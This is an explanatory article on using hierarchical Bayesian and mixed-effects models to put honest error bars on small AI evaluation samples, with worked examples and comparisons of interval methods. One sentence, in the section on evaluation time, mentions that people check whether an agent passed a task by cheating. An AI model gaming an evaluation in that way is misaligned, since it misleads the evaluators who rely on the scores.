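# Hierarchical Bayesian and mixed-effects models for small-sample AI evaluation results

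## Why evaluation scores are nested data

Hierarchical Bayesian models and mixed-effects models are statistical methods for grouped data, such as test scores from pupils within classes within schools. AI evaluation results are also grouped, with several attempts at each task, several tasks in each subject area, and usually more than one AI system attempting the same tasks. Results within a group tend to be similar, so thirty attempts spread over six tasks usually carry less information about general ability than one attempt at each of thirty tasks. Both methods include the grouping in the model instead of averaging over it.

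The methods are much older than AI testing. Around 1950, the American geneticist Charles Henderson worked out equations that let animal breeders separate a bull's genetic merit from the quality of the herds in which its daughters lived. Education researchers later used the same mathematics to separate the effect of a school from the effect of the students it admits, and medical statisticians used it for repeated measurements on patients and for trials spread over many hospitals. Two government bodies have since taken it up for AI. In May 2025, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presented a framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI systems for the British government. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and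 colleagues, 2026) as report AI 800-3. NIST's accompanying announcement, *New Report*, described mixed-effects models as established in other fields but uncommon among AI evaluators.

In this subject, "model" can mean either the AI model being tested or the statistical model, which is the set of equations an analyst fits to the test results. A task is one test item, such as a multiple-choice question or a software project that would take a person weeks. A run is one attempt by an AI model at a task. Repeated runs of the same task can end differently because AI models usually generate text with some randomness, and an early choice can change everything after it.

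### Why tests of frontier AI models are small

Many tests of the most capable AI models now have them work as agents, which costs far more than asking multiple-choice questions, where the cost is almost nothing. Agents read files, run commands and revise their work over dozens of steps, and each step needs at least one call to the model. *EarlyEval* (2026), which proposes cutting these costs by predicting outcomes early, puts the cost of one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of software problems, at several hundred dollars. That benchmark is among the cheaper ones per task. For long AI research tasks, *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) gives an average cost per task of $89.90 for Claude Opus 4.7, $16.50 for GPT-5.5 and $3.90 for LongCat-2.0, with three runs for each pairing of model and task.

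Costs can be far higher. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, requires an AI model to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. One run of one of the largest tasks cost $2,600 and took 19 days. A run of a smaller task, rebuilding a bioinformatics toolkit, cost $251 and took 14 hours.

AI models also get cheaper. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023. This makes last year's tests affordable but helps less with new ones, because evaluators move on to longer tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent uses thousands of tokens (the fragments of text that AI companies bill for) on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long one. The institute saw this relationship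 in software engineering and cybersecurity and has not tested it elsewhere.

Evaluations can be expensive even when each run is not, because they require many runs. AISI's *HiBayES* announcement spoke of hundreds of dollars to solve one task. The institute's later cybersecurity tests were much cheaper, at about $10 per run on average and under $60 at most, as AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported in March 2026. But at $10 a run, 70 tasks with five runs each cost $3,500 for every AI model under every setting. The institute acknowledged that its samples were large enough to show that bigger budgets helped, but too small to estimate success rates precisely.

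Good tasks are also scarce, and cheaper computing does not produce more of them, because an expert has to write each one, check that it is solvable, and make sure that the scoring works. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks used by METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Only 31 of the tasks would take a human eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on five of those. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was correspondingly imprecise. It estimated that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take humans 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that these capabilities were "getting harder to measure".

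The most difficult evaluations have very small samples. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results from five attempts per AI model at each of 70 tasks, eight of which were at expert level. AISI also runs "cyber ranges", simulated networks that an agent has to attack from start to finish. A run costs about $85 for two of the AI models in that comparison. AISI has published results on two ranges for the strongest AI models it has tested, with ten attempts at each range. A version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one range in six of ten attempts and the other in three. NIST found that the Chinese AI model Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, built a first test of inventive research around a single discovery, with thousands of dollars of computing time for the experiments.

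Evaluators also run short of time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six runs per task, about 1,000 in all, which should take a day. In practice an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment fails, tasks need repair, and people have to check whether the agent passed by cheating.

### What a simple average discards

Take two invented AI models, A and B, which both attempt the same six tasks five times. The table gives the number of successes.

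| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| AI model B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 18 of 30 (60%) |

The numbers for AI model A are made up, but the pattern is realistic. METR found the same pattern with an agent running GPT-5. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

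Another AI model, with 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 successes, would also score 50%, but its chance of success is close to a coin toss on every task, whereas A is reliable on some tasks and very poor on others. More runs would give a quite precise estimate of the second model's score but would do little for A's, which depends mostly on which six tasks the testers happened to write. If they had written another easy task in place of task 6, A would have scored 20 of 30, or 67%, with no change in its ability. The 50% score doesn't show this difference between the models. Luettgau and colleagues object to averaging repeats before analysis because it discards the variation between them, so no later calculation can use it.

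The two percentages also don't show that A and B attempted the same tasks. B does at least as well as A on every task, and its three extra successes come one each from tasks 3, 4 and 5. This task-by-task comparison is more informative than scores of 60% and 50% on unrelated sets of tasks would be.

Statisticians have a word for each kind of structure here. Data are *nested* when each lower-level unit belongs to just one higher-level unit, as runs belong to tasks:

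result = average + task_j + run_k(j)

The subscript k(j) means "run k of task j". Run 3 of task 1 has nothing special in common with run 3 of task 2. Data are *crossed* when the same units turn up in combination with each other:

result = average + AI model_i + task_j

Task 4 is the same task whether A or B attempts it. The example is therefore crossed in AI models and tasks, with runs nested inside each pairing of the two. (These formulas show the structure only; pass-or-fail results need the machinery below.)

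Real tests often have more levels. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes evaluation data as responses within tasks, and tasks within combinations of AI model and settings such as the token budget. On the MirrorCode leaderboard, each AI model must rebuild 15 programs in two programming languages, with three runs of each version. That makes 90 results per AI model, but a program that is hard to rebuild in one language is probably hard in the other. Epoch AI therefore reports an average across the 15 programs.

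### From counts to a regression

The *binomial distribution* gives the probability of k successes in n runs, if every run succeeds with the same probability p and the runs do not influence each other:

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of orders in which k successes can occur in n runs. If A's true success rate on task 3 is 80%, the probability of exactly four successes in five is 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 41%.

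The formula also lets us check the simple average. Suppose A had a 50% chance of passing every run of every task. On any given task, all five runs would pass or all five would fail with probability 2 × 0.5⁵, or 1 in 16. A has four such tasks out of six, and the chance of four or more is about 1 in 5,000. A single success rate is therefore implausible for A, so p must vary from task to task.

To let it vary, an analyst wants to add up effects: so much for the AI model, so much for the task. Adding probabilities directly soon gives nonsense such as 110%. The usual remedy is the *logit* scale, the logarithm of the odds:

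logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, 80% has 1.39 and 20% has −1.39. The scale has no upper or lower limit, so every sum converts back into a valid probability. But 0% and 100% lie at minus and plus infinity, so if an AI model passed task 1 five times out of five, its observed pass rate has an infinite logit.

A *generalised linear model*, or GLM, is a regression in which the outcome can follow a distribution other than the normal one, and a function such as the logit links that outcome to a sum of effects:

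logit(p) = β₀ + β₁x

Let x be 0 for A and 1 for B. The best fit to the table is β₀ = 0 and β₁ = 0.41, which give 50% for A and 60% for B. So far the GLM has only reproduced the averages, because it treats all 30 runs of an AI model as alike.

### The simplest mixed-effects model

The next step is a separate effect for each task, and there are two ways to include one. A *fixed effect* is a coefficient that the analyst estimates without assuming anything about how it relates to the others:

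t₁, t₂, …, t₆ = six unrelated numbers

This works badly here. Both AI models passed tasks 1 and 2 every time, so the best estimates for those two are infinitely easy, and task 6 is infinitely hard. Nor do six unrelated numbers provide any basis for predicting a seventh task. A *random effect* is instead a draw from a distribution whose spread the analyst estimates from the data:

t_j ~ Normal(0, σ²)

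The symbol ~ means "follows the distribution", and σ is how far a task typically is from average difficulty, in logits. All six tasks now contribute to one estimate of σ, and each task's estimate moves towards the common mean, which is called shrinkage.

Put together, the simplest mixed-effects model for the example has three lines:

y_ij ~ Binomial(5, p_ij)

logit(p_ij) = a_i + t_j

t_j ~ Normal(0, σ²)

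In the first line, y_ij is the number of successes in five runs of AI model i on task j, with a success probability specific to that pairing. In the second, this probability depends on the AI model's ability a_i and the task effect t_j, which is higher for easier tasks. The statistical model is called "mixed" because the abilities are fixed effects and the task effects are random. Its full name is generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), because the outcomes are binomial rather than normal.

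Suppose A has ability 0 and B has ability 1. On a task of average difficulty (t = 0), A succeeds 50% of the time and B 73%. Their success rates are 88% and 95% on an easy task (t = 2), and 12% and 27% on a hard one (t = −2). The difference in ability is one logit throughout, but the difference in success rates is 23, 7 and 15 percentage points, respectively.

These three lines contain three assumptions. First, B's advantage over A, in logits, is the same on every task, so the equations cannot represent an AI model that is better at cryptography and worse at web attacks. Second, the tasks are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known beforehand marks one as harder than another. Third, the task effects follow a normal distribution. This is compatible with having many tasks that are always passed or always failed, because a normal distribution in logits can put many success rates near 0% or 100%.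 With σ = 4 and an ability of 0, for example, about 23% of tasks have a success rate above 95% and another 23% have one below 5%.

### Maximum likelihood and Bayesian fitting

An analyst can fit the same three lines in two ways. *Maximum likelihood* picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable:

θ̂ = the θ that maximises P(data | θ)

Here θ stands for the unknown quantities. For A's single success in five runs of task 4, the likelihood is 5p(1 − p)⁴, which peaks at p = 20%. In the mixed-effects model the task effects are unknown, so the software averages the likelihood over all the values they could take under the normal distribution, then finds the a_A, a_B and σ that maximize this average. This gives one estimate for each, with a standard error that depends on how sharply the likelihood falls away from its peak.

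*Bayesian* fitting begins with a *prior*, written P(θ), a probability distribution for the unknowns before the data come in. Multiplying it by the likelihood gives the *posterior*, the distribution after the data:

P(θ | data) ∝ P(data | θ) × P(θ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". With a prior that treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, one success in five gives a posterior with a mean of 29%. A 95% *credible interval* is a range from l to u that holds 95% of this distribution:

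P(l < θ < u | data) = 0.95

For task 4, the interval runs from 4% to 64%, which is about as precise as five runs allow. A conventional 95% confidence interval is defined differently, as the result of a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated tests.

Luettgau and colleagues argue that maximum likelihood also has a hidden assumption, since it amounts to using a uniform prior. This is right in a narrow sense. The posterior under a uniform prior and the likelihood both peak at 20%, but maximum likelihood gives only that value, while a Bayesian analysis gives the whole posterior distribution. Whether a prior is uniform also depends on the scale, because a prior that is flat in percentages is not flat in logits.

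In practice, the mixed-effects model and the hierarchical Bayesian model differ mostly in how they treat σ. Six tasks give little information about how much tasks vary in general. Maximum likelihood gives a single best estimate of σ, and standard software then estimates the individual task effects as if that value were certain. A hierarchical Bayesian model gives σ a prior and a posterior, as it does every other parameter, so the estimates of A and B reflect the uncertainty about σ. However, the analyst has to choose the prior, and with six tasks the choice can affect the results.

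The posterior for a single success rate has an exact formula. The one for the full example, with two abilities, six task effects and σ, does not, so software draws a large sample from it by *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, or MCMC. In the simplest version the computer starts at some set of values θ, proposes a random small move to θ′, and accepts the move with probability

min(1, [P(data | θ′) × P(θ′)] / [P(data | θ) × P(θ)])

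For task 4 under the uniform prior, the posterior densities at 40% and 20% are in the ratio 0.2592 to 0.4096, so the computer accepts a proposed move from 20% to 40% 63% of the time. It always accepts the move back. After many thousands of steps, the chain has spent time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so the analyst can estimate probabilities by counting draws. Cutting off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the draws leaves a 95% credible interval, and the share of draws in which a_B exceeds a_A is the probability that B is the more able AI model. Successive draws resemble each other, and a chain can get stuck, so analysts first run several chains from different starting points and check that they give similar results.

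## What a simple average estimates, and how wrong its error bar can be

AI model A passed 15 of its 30 runs on six tasks. Its score of 50% is the best single estimate of both how often A succeeds on these six tasks and how often it would succeed on tasks of this kind in general. The second estimate needs a far wider error bar because six tasks give limited information about tasks in general.

### Two targets

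Keller and colleagues distinguish *benchmark accuracy*, an AI model's success rate on the exact tasks in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, its success rate on all potential tasks similar to those in the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same distinction in terms of noise. Someone who cares only about a specific set of questions needs to measure only "prediction noise", the randomness between runs. A claim about underlying ability must also account for "data noise", which exists because the testers could have picked other questions. Rerunning the same questions cannot reveal data noise.

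Which accuracy to estimate depends on what the result is for. A company checking whether an update has broken any of the 200 jobs its customers rely on wants benchmark accuracy, because it only needs to know about those jobs. An institute testing for hacking ability wants generalized accuracy, because real attacks will involve tasks that aren't in its test. NIST observes that evaluators often want to make the broader claim, and asks them to state which quantity they are estimating.

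*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) defines generalized accuracy using the unrealistic assumption that the questions in a test are random draws from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population of questions. In practice, experts write the tasks they can think of and keep those that a computer can score. An error bar for generalized accuracy therefore reflects the chance of getting these tasks rather than others that the same process might have produced. It does not cover any bias in the process itself, such as a preference for tidy, easily scored problems.

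### The variance of an average

Let y_jk be 1 if run k of task j succeeds and 0 if it fails. Let p_j be the AI model's long-run success rate on task j, and μ the mean of these rates over the whole population of tasks. Every result then splits into three parts:

y_jk = μ + (p_j − μ) + (y_jk − p_j)

The part in the first bracket is how much easier or harder task j is than usual for this AI model, and the part in the last bracket is the luck of the run. With T tasks and R runs of each, the error of the average is

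average − μ = [mean of (p_j − μ) over T tasks] + [mean of (y_jk − p_j) over T × R runs]

If tasks are independent draws, and runs of a task are independent of each other, the variance of each mean is the variance of a single term divided by the number of terms. The two parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

Var(average) = σ²_B / T + σ²_W / (TR)

Here σ²_B is the between-task variance, the spread of the true success rates p_j. The within-task variance σ²_W is the average of p_j(1 − p_j), a quantity that is largest for tasks with a success rate near one half and zero for tasks that always succeed or always fail. Running each task more times shrinks only the within-task term. The square root of the whole expression is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the average and the quantity it estimates.

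For benchmark accuracy, the between-task term drops out because the six tasks are the entire target. Their selection adds no error, so the only error comes from random variation between runs.

A's observed success rates are 100%, 100%, 80%, 20%, 0% and 0%. An unbiased estimate of the run-to-run variance on one task is the observed rate times one minus that rate, times R/(R − 1). This is 0.8 × 0.2 × 5/4 = 0.2 for task 3, the same for task 4, and zero for the other four, so the average is 0.067. The standard error for these six tasks is

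√(0.067 / 30) = 0.047

For the population of tasks, the easiest method is to treat each task's success rate as one observation. The spread of the six rates already reflects both sources of variation. Their variance is 0.236, so the standard error is

√(0.236 / 6) = 0.198

Subtracting the part due to runs, 0.067/5, leaves an estimate of 0.223 for σ²_B. The choice of tasks therefore accounts for about 94% of the variance in A's average. Even infinitely many runs of the same six tasks would reduce the standard error only from 0.198 to 0.193, so a much more precise test would need more tasks.

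Another common calculation, which is wrong for both targets, treats the 30 runs as 30 independent observations and gives a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.091.

| Calculation for AI model A | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| These six tasks only | 0.047 | 41% to 59% |
| 30 runs treated as unrelated | 0.091 | 32% to 68% |
| Population of tasks | 0.198 | −1% to 101% |

The intervals in the first two rows are the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The last row uses a multiplier of 2.57 from the t-distribution because the spread is estimated from only six numbers. An interval that runs from below 0% to above 100% is useless because it rules out no possible score. The better intervals described below are still not narrow.

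The figure of 0.198 is uncertain too. The other AI model from the previous section scored 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, so its success rates are closer together than luck alone would usually make them. The same formula gives it a standard error of 0.045, but if every task really had a 50% success rate, the correct figure would be 0.091. With so few tasks, an estimate of spread can easily be off by a factor of two.

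### Coverage

Researchers usually judge an error bar by its *coverage*, which is how often a method's 95% intervals contain the true value. Nobody knows the true value in a real evaluation, so researchers measure coverage by simulation. They choose a true success rate, simulate thousands of tests from it, compute an interval for each, and count how many intervals contain the chosen rate. A good method has coverage of about 95%. Lower coverage means the intervals are too narrow, and higher coverage means they are wider than necessary.

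Coverage is defined only for a stated target. Suppose 0.198 is the correct standard error for A on the population of tasks, and errors are roughly normal. Nominal 95% intervals built on 0.091 would then contain the population rate about 63% of the time, and those built on 0.047 about 36%. For the six tasks alone, however, intervals built on 0.091 are almost twice as wide as necessary.

Collecting more data can make this worse. If A attempted each of the six tasks 500 times, pooling all 3,000 runs would give a standard error of 0.009, while the correct one for the population would still be about 0.193. Coverage would fall to around 7%. Messing (2026) reports the same pattern in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, where the omitted variation comes from the choice of AI judge and the wording of its prompt. Naive standard errors were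 53% to 70% smaller than corrected ones, and coverage dropped as the sample grew.

Intervals can also fail because they estimate the wrong quantity. The job-search company Indeed simulated an AI model that gives the right label 70% of the time, with five runs for each of 200 inputs. One method took the most common of the five answers for each input and computed an interval from those. None of the 2,000 simulated intervals contained 70%. Majority voting is more accurate than a single run (with two possible labels, a vote of three runs would be right 78% of the time), so the intervals estimated the accuracy of the vote instead of the accuracy of a single run.

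### NIST's comparison of three methods

NIST AI 800-3 compares three ways of estimating both targets, using simulated data and the results of 22 AI models on three benchmarks. The benchmarks are GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). The first method, which NIST calls the simple average, computes the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question results by √n, where n is the number of questions. The "regression-free" method also averages, but it uses several runs per question and a variance formula that fits the target. The third method is a mixed-effects model, or GLMM.

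For benchmark accuracy, the simple average's intervals were much too wide because it counts differences between questions as a source of error, although the questions are fixed. This is like using 0.198 for A where 0.047 is correct. For generalized accuracy, the simple average's intervals were valid. The regression-free intervals were narrower, which NIST attributes to the extra runs per question, and the GLMM's were narrower still. NIST shows the GLMM's gain in a chart for GPQA-Diamond but gives no percentage. All three methods gave similar estimates. NIST also notes that two AI models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so the choice of target can determine whether a report ranks one model above the other.

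The simple average gave a valid but less precise estimate of generalized accuracy, and part of the improvement came from running each question more often. The GLMM's further gain depends on assumptions that an average doesn't need. The simplest GLMM assumes normally distributed task effects and a constant gap in logits between AI models. NIST therefore claims only that GLMMs are more efficient "when well specified". If the assumptions are wrong, the narrower interval may be too narrow, although NIST notes that GLMMs provide some ways of checking them.

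GLMMs also provide information that an average does not. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated question effects showed that chemistry was particularly hard for the 22 AI models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for humans and AI models, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for humans.

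The GLMM also separates the two variances in the formula above. The tested AI models averaged roughly 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, "Penguins in a Table" (word problems about small tables) and "Formal Fallacies" (judging whether arguments are valid). Performance varied more between questions on Penguins in a Table than on Formal Fallacies, and less between runs of the same question. For pass-or-fail results, the between-task and within-task variances add up to μ(1 − μ), so with a single run per question the two tests would have about the same standard error. Repeated runs would help more on Formal Fallacies, where more of the variation comes from chance differences between runs of the same question.

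None of this evidence comes from very small tests. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, whereas many agent evaluations have a few dozen tasks at most. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, notes that Keller and colleagues cover only pass-or-fail data and warn that very small benchmarks limit the usefulness of any frequentist method (one that does not use priors).

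### Miller's standard errors

Before NIST reported, Miller, who works at the AI company Anthropic, had already made a well-developed case for putting correct error bars on averages in November 2024. At the time, AI developers usually just printed the highest score in bold. Miller's proposal applied standard methods from the social sciences to AI evaluations.

For repeated runs, Miller recommended averaging each question's scores across runs and computing the standard error from those averages, which gives the 0.198 above for A. He warned against pooling all the answers as if they were independent, which gives 0.091. He also derived a standard error for the difference between two AI models that answer the same questions, which is smaller when both tend to do badly on the same questions.

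Questions can also come in groups, for example when several ask about one passage of text. Miller's remedy is the *clustered standard error*:

SE² = (1/n²) × Σ_c [Σ_i (s_ic − s̄)]²

Here s_ic is the score on question i in group c, s̄ is the overall average and n is the number of questions. The formula sums the deviations from the average within each group, then squares each sum. If scores in a group tend to be high or low together, their deviations add up and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the deviations mostly cancel.

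Miller applied this to results from Anthropic's AI models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each translated into several languages to make 2,500 questions, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. Miller concluded that Meta's published error bars for its Llama 3 models were probably too narrow on reading-comprehension tests.

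The clustered formula works well with hundreds of groups but less well with a handful. If A's six tasks are the groups, the deviations within each task add up to 2.5, 2.5, 1.5, −1.5, −2.5 and −2.5, and the standard error is √(29.5/900), or 0.181. This is 9% below 0.198 because the formula in effect divides by the number of groups rather than by that number minus one. With 588 passages, the difference would be negligible.

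Miller also advised against trying to reduce variance by lowering an AI model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its output is. This changes the system being tested and may not reduce the total variance. Suppose an AI model's success rates on true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The between-question variance is then 1/12 and the within-question variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4 in a single run. At temperature zero the model always gives its most likely answer, so every success rate becomes either 0% or 100%. The within-question variance disappears, but the between-question variance triples to 1/4. The total for a single run is still 1/4, and averaging repeated runs can no longer reduce it.

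### When the normal approximation fails

Multiplying a standard error by 1.96 to get a 95% confidence interval relies on the *central limit theorem*, under which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a normal distribution. Miller's paper mostly covered tests with hundreds or thousands of questions, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argued that the approximation is unsafe with fewer than a few hundred questions.

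Their basic simulation drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in all. They computed several kinds of interval for each dataset, at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%. Normal intervals fell well short of their stated coverage in small samples and approached it as the samples grew. The *bootstrap*, which resamples the observed results thousands of times and measures how much the average varies, was no better.

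Much of this failure comes from perfect and zero scores. If an AI model answers every question correctly, the estimated variance is zero, and the 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%. If true success rates are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, every score from 0 to N is equally likely, so a fraction 2/(N + 1) of datasets give an interval of zero width, which misses the true rate. Normal intervals therefore can't cover the true rate more than 50% of the time with three questions, 82% with ten or 94% with thirty, even if they are right in every other case.

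The normal interval is also unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. With 20 questions, it extends below 0% when the score is under 16% and above 100% when the score is over 84%, except that a score of exactly 0% or 100% gives an interval with no width. Bowyer and colleagues showed both problems in the results of several AI models on a 20-question test of tool use.

The remedies are simple, at least when each result is independent. The *Wilson interval*, which dates from 1927, contains every success rate p that would put the observed rate p̂ within 1.96 of its own standard errors:

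[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Its centre is roughly what the score would be after adding two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures, so it never shrinks to nothing. The *Clopper–Pearson* or exact interval contains every rate that an exact binomial test would not reject. Its coverage is never below 95%, but it is usually wider than it needs to be. A Bayesian can start from a uniform prior, and then the posterior is a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1:

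p | data ~ Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures)

These methods suit Kimi K3's single success in ten attempts at a simulated network attack, because the attempts were separate runs of one fixed task. The normal interval runs from −9% to 29%. The Wilson interval is 2% to 40%, the exact interval is 0.3% to 45%, and a uniform prior gives 2% to 41%. Under all three of these better methods, the true rate could well be above 30%.

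In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, both the Wilson and the Bayesian intervals had close to the right coverage even in the smallest samples. However, the setup favored the Bayesian method because the true success rates were drawn from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior. A Bayesian interval always has correct average coverage when its prior matches the distribution of true rates. Bowyer and colleagues also tested priors that didn't match, with true rates concentrated around 50%, 83% or 17%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small samples, but this problem faded fairly quickly with more data.

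In an independent check, Arawjo simulated tests of 15 to 100 tasks with twelve true success rates from 2% to 98%. He also drew small samples from large sets of real evaluation results and treated each full set's average as the true value. The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals for pass-or-fail tasks with one run each.

| Tasks | Normal, simulated | Bootstrap, simulated | Wilson, simulated | Normal, real results | Wilson, real results |
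|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 69.4% | 95.6% | 84.9% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 79.7% | 95.9% | 90.7% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 87.8% | 95.2% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 94.6% | 94.9% | 96.2% |

The normal interval did much better on real results than on simulated ones, probably because the simulation included so many extreme success rates. With 100 real results, it was fine. But the Wilson interval was good everywhere and takes no extra work. In the worst combination of success rate and sample size, the Wilson interval's coverage was 90.8%, against 16.6% for the normal interval.

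### The fair rival to a hierarchical model

A Wilson interval with n = 30, which runs from 33% to 67%, would still be wrong for A's generalized accuracy because it treats the 30 runs as independent. Repeated runs need a method that handles both small samples and grouping.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated this situation as well, with 2, 6, 20 or 60 groups of five questions. The six-group case has exactly the shape of A's results, with tasks as the groups and runs in place of questions. They gave each group its own success rate, drawn from a distribution around the overall rate θ:

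p_j ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

A large d makes all groups alike, and a small d makes most of them nearly always pass or nearly always fail. With this distribution, the number of successes in a group follows a *beta-binomial* distribution. θ had a uniform prior and d a gamma prior with a mean of 1. To fit the model, the researchers drew 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the priors, weighted each pair by how probable it made the observed counts, and resampled the pairs by weight. The credible interval is the middle 95% of the resampled θ values.

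This was the only method they tried that had the right coverage at every sample size. Clustered standard errors failed in small samples, and so did every method that ignored the groups. The beta-binomial method gives an interval of about 22% to 78% for A's results.

The method that did better than averages here is a hierarchical Bayesian model, since θ and d have priors of their own. The simulation again favored the Bayesian method, because it drew θ and d from the same priors that the method used. Bowyer and colleagues also had no strong conventional method to compare it with, because they knew of no readily available frequentist method designed for small clustered samples.

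Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tested one. The problem was how to measure a text classifier's accuracy when each person in the sample has written several texts, which has the same structure as several runs per task. The method replaces the number of observations in the Wilson formula with an *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. It has three steps:

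1. Estimate the *intraclass correlation* ρ, the share of the total variance that lies between groups: ρ = σ²_B / (σ²_B + σ²_W). For A this is 0.223/0.289, or 0.77.
2. Divide the number of observations by 1 + ρ(R − 1). For A this is 30/4.08, or 7.4. Its 30 runs are worth about seven independent ones.
3. Multiply by (1.96/t)², where t is the t-distribution's multiplier for the number of groups minus one. For A, t is 2.57, which leaves an effective sample of 4.3.

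The Wilson formula with n = 4.3 gives A an interval of 16% to 84%. This takes a few minutes with a calculator and a table of the t-distribution.

In Anglin's simulations the true accuracy was 90%, with 5 to 50 people in each sample and about 30 texts per person. An interval that ignored the grouping contained the true accuracy only about 65% of the time. With 20 people, coverage for an interval of the closely related Agresti–Coull type was 93.0% after the first two steps and 94.7% after all three. The normal interval was still too narrow with these corrections. Anglin's groups differed much less from one another than A's tasks, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.1, but with 30 texts per person instead of five runs per task, the loss of information was about the same, a factor of four. The study tested only one true accuracy and one degree of correlation, so it does not show that the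 method works equally well when most tasks are all-or-nothing.

With a few hundred tasks, even these adjustments become unnecessary. In Indeed's simulation with 200 inputs and five runs each, an ordinary normal interval computed from the input-level averages had 94.7% coverage, and results were as good with 100 and 400 inputs. This was an easy case because the inputs differed very little in difficulty (intraclass correlation 0.025). Arawjo's software does not report any statistics on fewer than 15 items, which would exclude A's six tasks.

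A hierarchical model should be compared with an average that has a correct error bar for the stated target. An average with no error bar is a weak baseline, though a common one. According to Arawjo, only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics. Pooling the runs is also a weak baseline, since any method that accounts for the grouping of runs by task will beat it. For A, most of the correction comes from counting tasks instead of runs, which widens the interval from 33–67% to 16–84% without a hierarchical model. The beta-binomial model's narrower interval of 22–78% is an improvement only if its assumptions about how tasks vary are right, and with six tasks those assumptions come largely from the priors.

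## Partial pooling: when borrowing from other tasks reduces error

The intervals for AI model A were for one overall score. Evaluators often also want a score for each subject area, for example to learn whether a model is better at cryptography than at web attacks. A small test has only a few tasks per area, so each area's average is very imprecise. Partial pooling combines each area's results with those from all the other areas, which makes the estimates more accurate on average but can make some of them less accurate.

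### Three estimates for one domain

Suppose a cybersecurity test has several domains with five tasks each. An AI model succeeds 50% of the time overall and 80% of the time in cryptography. How often would it succeed on cryptography tasks in general?

With *no pooling*, the estimate is 80%, because it uses only the five cryptography tasks. With *complete pooling* it is 50%, because all domains count as equally hard. *Partial pooling* gives a weighted average of the two:

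estimate = w × group mean + (1 − w) × overall mean

The weight w depends on how much the groups really differ and how noisy their averages are. Let t be the standard deviation of the domains' true success rates, and let v be the sampling variance of one domain's average. If a domain's true rate lies a distance d from the overall mean, the weighted estimate misses by (1 − w)d on average and has a variance of w²v. The average of d² over all domains is t², so

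average squared error = (1 − w)²t² + w²v

This is smallest when

w = t² / (t² + v)

Suppose t is 0.15, so most domains are within 15 percentage points of the overall mean. Suppose also that the tasks' success rates within a domain have a standard deviation of 0.45, which is realistic for tasks that an AI model nearly always passes or nearly always fails (the figure for A's six tasks was 0.49). The average of five tasks then has a variance of 0.45²/5, or 0.0405, and w is 0.0225/(0.0225 + 0.0405), or 0.36. The estimate for cryptography is 0.36 × 80% + 0.64 × 50%, or about 61%.

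| Method | w | Average squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 1 | 0.0405 | 20 points |
| Complete pooling | 0 | 0.0225 | 15 points |
| Partial pooling | 0.36 | 0.0145 | 12 points |

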